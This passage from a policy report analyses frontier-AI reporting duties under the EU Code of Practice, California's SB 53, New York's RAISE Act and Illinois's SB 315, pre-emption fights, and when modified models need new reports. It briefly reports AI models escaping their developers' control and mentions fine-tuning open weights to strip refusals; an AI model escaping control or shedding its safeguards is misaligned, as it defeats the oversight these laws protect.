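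A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under the Act, but it must also "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Because the Act doesn't define adequate means and the Commission has already confirmed that the Code is adequate, such a provider has a reason to imitate the Code.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code has more freedom over timing. Suppose that Alder, from the earlier examples, had never signed and gave the Commission an equivalent of the Model Report five weeks after placing its model on the market. Articles 53 and 55 don't say when a provider must demonstrate its alternative means of compliance, so Alder wouldn't have missed a deadline, as a signatory would have. The Commission could request the technical documentation at once, and it could object if the delay showed that Alder hadn't assessed the risks before release,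 but it couldn't treat the five weeks alone as a breach of either article.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, states in its objectives that even adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A harmonised European standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests from Europe's standards bodies, would offer more protection, because a provider that followed it would be legally presumed to meet the obligations it covered. The Act lets providers rely on the Code only until such a standard appears. Unless the standard also requires a report by the time a model is placed on the market, the EU's main deadline could lose much of its force.

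## What California requires and by when

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. EU law doesn't guarantee the public a report by then. Although California's deadline is strict, the report can be short. A smaller developer can comply with a page of basic facts, and a large one with summaries of tests it designed itself.

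### Two tiers of developer

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company can therefore come under the law months before it has a model to sell, although it does not have to publish a report until it deploys one. The law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

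A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, not just revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain with that much revenue would count as large from its first frontier model. A start-up that has raised billions but sold almost nothing would not, because investment isn't revenue. If that start-up's revenue for 2026 passed $500 million in October, it would still have to publish only the shorter report for a model deployed in December, but the longer one for a model deployed in January 2027.

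Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer, because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Three trade groups quoted this warning in a letter criticising the bill. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The lower tier only partly addresses this concern, because small developers have to publish some information but none of it has to be about risk.

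### What each tier must publish

Every frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish a transparency report on its website. The report must include the website's address, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

A large developer must add summaries of:

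- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model, carried out under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A complete Californian report could therefore give a hospital no information about how often the model invents drug doses. The White House signatories had promised to report significant limitations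 and effects on fairness, but SB 53 requires neither.

A developer can comply by publishing the report's required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". Only the required information is due by deployment, so the developer may add other chapters to its system card later.

In its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". If SB 53 had covered that model, and Google's framework had required tests for those capabilities, Google would have had to summarise the results by the day of deployment.

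The law doesn't define "concurrently". On a strict reading, a system card published six hours after a launch is late, though a lawsuit over such a short delay seems unlikely. The law also requires developers to give the model's release date but not the date of the report. Outsiders need both dates to calculate the publication lag, and one can easily be missing, as in xAI's card for Grok 4, which gives only the date of its last update.

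### The framework and the confidential summaries

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Public |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Continuous, with no separate date | Public |
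| Review the framework | Large developers | At least once a year | Nobody, unless the framework changes |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Large developers | Within 30 days | Public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, the security of unreleased weights, and the use of outside assessors. The developer must then follow its framework, whereas under the Seoul commitments a company that ignored its own framework risked only bad publicity.

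The company can still change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, drops a demanding biology test from its framework on 1 March and deploys a model the next day. Its transparency report is due on 2 March, but the new framework and explanation aren't due until 31 March. Until Alder publishes them, readers could see a summary of the tests it ran without knowing that it had just dropped one. The statute doesn't clearly settle whether the old framework binds Alder until the new one is published. Requiring developers to publish a change before deploying any model under it would close this gap.

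A developer may conclude from its yearly review that nothing needs changing, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it carried out the review.

The three-month interval for summaries on internal use is a default, and a large developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services, the state's emergency management agency, in writing. The law doesn't expressly require the Office to agree. The trade groups thought the default was too frequent and worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

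### Where the deadline came from

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill SB 1047, was mainly about whether a developer could release a model. It would have required developers to assess before deployment whether a model could cause critical harm, and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk. They would also have had to hire outside auditors. The public would have had access to redacted records, but the September analysis of SB 53 gives no date for publishing them.

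Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic functions, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence. In June 2025, the working group he convened published Bommasani and colleagues' study, which adopted the principle of "trust but verify".

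The working group supplied the main argument for disclosure. It argued that AI developers, like the tobacco companies whose internal research the public had needed to see, know more about their products' risks than anyone else. The passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes don't specify when to publish. The timing probably came from industry practice, since the committee noted that developers typically make such disclosures at deployment, in model cards that vary widely in detail.

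SB 53 began as a smaller bill. Its title still referred only to foundation models, whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, when Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments on 9 July 2025 to make it a transparency law for the largest AI companies. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations. The July text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) set out for a hearing on 16 July, already contained the deadline that became law, although legislators later cut some of the required contents.

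| | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Models that need a report | Any new foundation model from a developer that has trained at least one above 10^26 operations | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Risk assessments | Results, including those of outside contractors, and steps taken in response | Summaries of the assessments and results |
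| Outside testers | How long and how fully they had access, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on them | Summary of the extent to which they took part |
| Decision to deploy a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | The reasons, the process and the limitations of the assessments | No specific requirement |

The change in which models are covered may turn out to be the largest of these. It lets a company sell a small model trained on a much larger one's outputs without publishing a report. The July text would have required one, although the company's framework could have excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk.

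The committee's July amendments went further than Wiener's text. They would have required developers to disclose in their transparency reports when a model exceeded a capability threshold and, from 2030, to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. By September, the audit requirement had been removed. Other amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, created the short report for smaller developers, and made the assessments of internal use no longer public. The committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns". In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blamed lobbying by the technology industry.

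The deadline seems to have survived because it added little to what the big developers already did. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. In their letter, as the committee reproduces it, the trade groups object to the penalties, the incident deadlines, the revenue threshold and the treatment of trade secrets, but not to the duty to publish a report by deployment.

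### How thin a punctual report can be

Suppose Alder publishes four sentences about risk on the day it deploys its model. It reports that it tested the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, and that the model stayed below every threshold. It also reports that an outside firm ran some of the tests, and that Alder applied the safeguards its framework requires for models at that level.

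With the basic facts added, this would arguably be enough, because it touches on all four subjects that a large developer must summarise. The attorney general could object that "below every threshold" is a conclusion, not a summary of results, and that seems a fair reading of the words. But the law sets no minimum length, doesn't require scores and doesn't define "summary". The committee wrote in both its analyses that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

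Alder chooses the tests, and a longer summary wouldn't help much if they were weak. If its framework calls for a multiple-choice quiz on virology, Alder must run the quiz and summarise the result, but it doesn't have to find out whether the model could guide a novice through an experiment. Under the European Code, the AI Office gets the full results with sample outputs, so an expert there could spot a weak quiz more easily than someone who had only Alder's four-sentence summary, which wouldn't reveal the problem.

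SB 53 provides some protection against evasive reports, though it is better at catching lies than omissions. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones may not make them about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If Alder's model had crossed a threshold, Alder couldn't write that it hadn't. The law also protects employees who assess such risks if they report a violation.

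The rule on redactions has a similar weakness. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This improves on the White House pledge, which let companies leave things out without telling anyone. But a company writing a summary rarely needs to redact. Alder could leave a poor test score out of its summary and argue that it doesn't have to explain the omission because it redacted nothing.

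### How much detail and checking is enough

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defended the basic design of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In their view, AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose evidence can help legislators write better rules later. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management, and government bodies verify their claims.

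The Carnegie report leaves open how detailed safety frameworks should be, and its summary lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The choice also affects transparency reports, because a large developer summarises in them the assessments its framework calls for, and a vague framework leads to vague summaries. The summary is more definite about verification, saying that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report also says that SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI.

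Several contributors were close to the law or to the companies it covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. They know the subject well but are likely to be sympathetic to the approach, so their call for stronger evaluation is more telling.

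SB 53 provides little verification of what developers report. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries, but the provisions on transparency reports don't require any agency to test models or routinely check developers' results. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's treatment of accountability as "vague", partly because it doesn't require independent audits. In September 2025, legislators removed an audit requirement that would have supplied much of the missing verification, though not before 2030.

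Defenders of a light rule have a good argument against letting the legislature choose the tests, since a test written into a statute could be obsolete within a year and developers might train their models to pass it. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that rules must keep pace with the technology. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also argued that, without a common legal duty, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and even a modest minimum would help prevent that.

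Security is another reason for brevity. The working group advised that developers could publish general details of risks but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, first warning those able to fix them. The trade groups cited this advice and added that developers shouldn't have to justify their redactions.

These are weak arguments against the July text, which let developers choose their own tests. It required them to publish the results and to reveal how much access outside testers had and what those testers were forbidden to disclose. A company could have changed its tests every month and still complied. It could also have redacted dangerous details, because the July text allowed redactions on similar grounds. There is a strong case for letting companies design their own assessments, but it doesn't justify letting them report the results in one sentence.

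When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation quote him as admitting that it "does a little, not enough". In September 2026, amid alarm over AI models that had escaped their developers' control, he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

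The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report, and go beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators adopted the recommendations, a developer could no longer satisfy the law just by summarising tests it designed itself.

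For now the law on reports is unchanged. Newsom has signed two bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to submit to an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029. Californian bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a stricter rule on what reports must contain, if passed in 2027, would begin in January 2028 unless legislators used an urgent procedure.

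## The New York and Illinois laws and the dispute over federal pre-emption

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, as California already does. One document can meet the deadline in all three states. The Trump administration has been trying for a year to displace state AI laws, but no court has struck down the reporting rules and Congress has not replaced them.

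### How New York's text changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers had to publish a "safety and security protocol" for preventing "critical harm". Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* says the act defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The act also banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

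Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the text imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 replace the whole article with a new one that mostly uses the wording of California's law.

The final act no longer bans risky releases. Instead, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and must follow that framework. MultiState notes that the act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. But the amendments arguably improved the law for readers who want to know about a particular model, because the new article requires a report on each model and sets a deadline for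 it. The old protocol was closer to a safety framework than to a safety report.

### What New York will require

The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same deadline as SB 53 and requires the same contents. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, and large ones must also publish summaries of risk assessments. The act also copies California's definition of "deploy", so the preview that Alder, the hypothetical developer, sold to forty customers on 2 March would start the duty in New York too, provided the model was developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If all forty customers were in Ohio, Alder might not have to publish anything under the act until the model reached New York.

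New York's law differs more from California's in how it supervises developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the act. Large developers must send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

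The office can also make rules, and the act allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks. It might also try to specify how much detail a summary of test results needs, which would address the main weakness of California's law. A developer would probably object that the legislature asked only for summaries.

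A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but doesn't cover the model's abilities. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially, and must pay a share of the office's running costs. Oddly, the act forbids a large developer from releasing a frontier model without disclosing its owners to the state, though it no longer forbids the release of a dangerous model.

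The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list should at least show which developers accept that they must produce the longer report.

### What Illinois adds

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its rules on model reports, including the deadline, are again close to California's. The act encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, doesn't require them to.

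Large developers must provide their summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says neither of the other states requires. This could make it easier to compare reports across companies, although the summaries may still lack detail.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will run the reporting system in consultation with the attorney general, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. Latham & Watkins notes that developers must also register with the state. Illinois's duty to publish a framework starts only in 2028, so a large developer's report for Illinois in 2027 will summarise assessments made under a framework that California and New York require but Illinois doesn't yet.

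From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the agency and the attorney general, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Wilson Sonsini describes the state's copy as redacted too. If so, the state may learn no more from the report than the public does.

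### What an auditor could learn about dates

A reader of Alder's website sees the release date Alder chose to print and perhaps a date on the report. If the forty preview customers say nothing, the reader cannot know that anyone was using the model on 2 March.

An auditor with access to Alder's records could find out when it opened the first outside account. The customers' contracts would help the auditor judge whether they were mainly evaluating the model or using it. The auditor could use the website's publishing log to check when the report went up, and whether Alder posted a bare page on the deadline and added the test results a month later. The auditor could also check whether Alder finished its tests before deployment, and whether it published a change to its framework within 30 days of making it.

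It is less certain that auditors will check the timing of reports. An auditor who focuses on whether Alder followed its framework may never compare the dates of its reports with the dates of its releases. Because the audit is annual, the public might not learn of a late report until more than a year after the release, and a "high-level" summary might not mention it at all.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that neither Illinois nor anywhere else has the infrastructure to conduct such audits credibly. This concern is serious when an auditor has to judge whether a biology test was hard enough, but much less so when the auditor is checking whether documents were published on time, because comparing an access log with a publishing log requires no new scientific methods.

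### One report for three states

| Document | Who owes it | When | To whom | In force from 1 January of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Public | 2026 in California; 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public | 2026 in California; 2027 in New York; 2028 in Illinois |
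| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months as a rule | The state's emergency agency in California and Illinois; the new office in New York | 2026 in California; 2027 in New York; 2028 in Illinois |
| Disclosure statement or registration | Large developers in New York; frontier developers in Illinois | In New York, before operating there, then every two years | The state | 2027 in New York and Illinois; none in California |
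| Audit summary and redacted audit report | Large developers | Within 30 days of receiving the audit | Public and state | 2028 in Illinois; none elsewhere |

The 2028 date for Illinois's internal-use summaries comes from *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a briefing by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

One report published on the day a model is deployed can satisfy all three states' rules on model reports. It needs the basic facts, the four summaries if the developer is large, and a machine-readable version of the risk summaries for Illinois. Alder's deployment was the preview on 2 March. Illinois would very likely date deployment the same way as the other two states, because the three laws have "nearly identical" definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

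Because the state laws are similar, a report as thin as Alder's, with its four sentences about risk, would be about as defensible in New York or Illinois as in California, at least until New York's office writes its own rules.

### The executive order and the courts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress the following March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement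 that federal rules override a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict.

None of these is a statute, and an executive order can't repeal a state law, though it can start lawsuits and put money at risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to pre-empt state law. This seems right about the order. The Commission's theory depends on a conflict between a federal scheme and the state rule, and it is hard to see what existing federal scheme a duty to publish a report would obstruct.

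The courts had not settled the pre-emption question by the end of November 2026. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, but in May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law based on notices. This suggests that a state may back down before a court rules. New York and Illinois, however, both completed their laws after the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were also continuing to legislate.

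### The case for one national rule

Supporters of pre-emption mainly want to avoid conflicting state rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weak so far for model reports, because one document is enough for all three laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as an apparently coordinated set that forms "a coherent compliance regime". OpenAI has endorsed the same approach under the name "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become the basis of a national standard. The patchwork argument would be stronger if New York's office added its own publication rules or a fourth state chose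 a different deadline.

The more interesting objection is that the problem remains even if the states' laws agree. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours pre-emption, warns that one state's restrictive law may become a de facto national standard. This fairly describes what has happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) applies almost the same phrase to the three laws together, because developers deploy their models nationwide. The laws therefore govern what people in Texas can read about a model, although Texas voters had no say in them.

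In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Their argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars states from excessively burdening interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law.

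The argument is weaker against a reporting rule than against a ban on releases. The largest developers were already publishing system cards, so the added burden is small, and people in other states lose nothing by being able to read a report that California required. MultiState suggests that New York's law may also be easier to defend in court because it covers only models with some connection to the state. California's law is more open to challenge because its definition of deployment has no such limit.

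Policymakers can support a federal AI law without wanting it to override state laws. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

### Bills that would replace the state reports

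In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three frontier laws. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the pre-emption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

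The FRONTIER Act would keep the states' deadline. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), all frontier developers would publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Even small developers would have to cover the model's capabilities and risk assessments, which is more than California requires of them. Large developers would also need a yearly audit. The bill counts a developer as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years. That would include some heavily funded start-ups that fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the rules alongside the federal government.

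In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 isn't "new". But the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace them.

A Senate draft would go further on substance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their text would also override state AI laws.

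Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

A federal floor would be hard to apply to these reports. The state and federal rules on timing are the same, so neither is more protective. Their rules on contents are each stricter in some respects. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part, which the July summary of the federal bill doesn't list among the report's contents, while the federal bill requires more of small developers. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, companies would still have to read all of them, and the sponsors would lose much of the uniformity they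 wanted. If courts compared each law as a whole, they would have to decide whether New York's 72-hour incident rule outweighs a federal audit.

The Illinois act lets a developer avoid duplication by declaring that it will rely on a federal standard, provided the standard matches the state's requirements for incident reports, risk assessments and audits. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports.

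The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees by late July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action as of September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then developers will already owe their reports in New York and Illinois.

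## When an updated model needs new documentation

Developers keep changing their models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools, or letting them use more computing on each answer. California requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law doesn't define the phrase. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Before signatories release a deliberate change that undermines their case for a model's safety, they must assess the model again and update its Model Report.

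The version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, because the developer chooses it. A company can announce a new version after a trivial fix, or keep the old name after months of extra training. A rule that requires new documentation after too few changes will leave customers with a description of a model they can no longer buy, but requiring it too often may delay the fix for a dangerous weakness until the developer finishes a report.

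### California's undefined phrase

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", according to the text in AGORA. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they can decide case by case without explaining their reasoning.

A large developer must follow its framework, so the attorney general could sue one that ignored its own test, but would find it harder to sue one that followed a lenient test. The attorney general could argue that the phrase has an ordinary meaning that companies cannot narrow. But the legislature asked each developer to explain how it makes the decision, which suggests that it meant to allow some discretion.

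Other Californian rules do little to clarify this phrase. The state's yearly review of the law's definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, covers "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but not this phrase. The law doesn't define a "material modification" of a framework either (DLA Piper, 2025). A court might compare the law with an earlier state law on training data, which requires documentation for each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system or service, according to the bill digest on the CalMatters website. New York and Illinois will also use California's phrase. New York's new office can make rules, so it may be the first authority to define the phrase.

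SB 53 does count later training when determining whether a model is a frontier model. The total of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, releases a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 does not require a report on it. If Alder then uses 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the next version is a frontier model. On the natural reading, Alder must publish a report on it as a "new frontier model", whether or not the change was substantial.

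Once a model has passed the threshold, the count no longer helps decide whether an update needs new documentation. Every later version is also above the threshold, whether Alder has added a tenth to the total or a millionth.

### Tests based on compute, capability or risk

A developer could measure a change to a model by the compute it took, what the model can now do, or the risk the model now poses.

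Under a compute test, Alder might publish a new report whenever further training adds more than 5 per cent to the compute originally used to train the model. Alder would know this figure in advance, so it could tell whether a report was due without testing the model. But the amount of training is a poor measure of its effect. Brief training on security exercises could make a model much better at breaking into networks, while lengthy training on poetry might add no danger. The test would also miss changes that need no training, such as giving the model new tools or allowing longer answers.

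A capability test compares what the old and new versions can do, and how large a change the developer counts strongly affects which updates need a new report. Suppose Alder counts only changes that take a model past a capability threshold in its framework, and sets the threshold for hacking at a score of 50 per cent. The model's score could rise from 20 to 45 per cent without a new report, and customers would still be reading about the weaker version.

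With a risk test, the developer checks whether the conclusions of its last report still hold. The test covers changes to safeguards as well as to abilities. If Alder switched off the filter that blocks questions about pathogens, the model would be no more capable but much more dangerous. The drawback is that Alder can't be sure whether the risk has changed until it tests the model, so it must do much of the work before it knows whether a report is due.

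The risk test fits the statute best. A large developer's report mainly summarises risk assessments, and those summaries become misleading when the risk changes. Smaller developers' reports contain no risk assessments, so the sensible test for them is whether a change has made one of the required facts wrong. For example, a model that could only produce text might now produce video.

None of these tests works well if the developer compares each version only with the one before. If Alder's hacking score rises by three points a month, it goes from 20 per cent in March to 38 per cent in September, though no single update looks substantial. SB 53 refers to a modified version of an "existing" model without specifying which earlier version is the baseline. The baseline should be the version that the last report describes.

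### When another company becomes the provider

The EU's rules depend on who changes the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities, as the start of the model's lifecycle. Anything the original provider does to the model after that counts as developing the same model, and "never a new model", according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A different company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, with its own duties.

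A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25, so a company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train it further would normally become a provider.

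The second company may not know the original model's training compute, since the documentation it is entitled to under Annex XII doesn't include it, but it may be able to estimate the figure. For some large language models, the guidelines suggest multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3 × 10^25 operations.

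If the company can't make an estimate, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a company that spends 5 × 10^24 operations on the model in the example is a provider only if it can't work out the original compute.

A new provider's documentation and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, such as testing the model and reporting incidents. If it has signed the Code's safety chapter, it must also produce its own Model Report.

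The Commission set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. But the test can miss some of the most dangerous changes because they take little compute. If a developer has published a model's weights, another company could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests using far less than a third of the original compute. That could greatly change the systemic risk, which the Commission says is one of its concerns. Because the one-third figure is only "indicative", the Commission could still try to treat the company as a provider, but the company could cite the figure in its defence.

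It can also be unclear who has modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface without giving them the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important, so the original provider might count as the modifier even though the customer chose the training data.

California has no one-third test. A company seems to become a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 computing operations itself, so a start-up that adapts another company's frontier model would not normally have to publish a report.

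### When a signatory must update its Model Report

The original provider's later versions are legally the same model, so the provider places it on the market only once, and the deadline for the first Model Report applies only once. For signatories, Measure 7.6 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues covers later versions.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. The Code gives five examples:

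- one of the conditions that the signatory listed in the report as defeating its justification has come about;
- the model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through more training or more computing per answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
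- new developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

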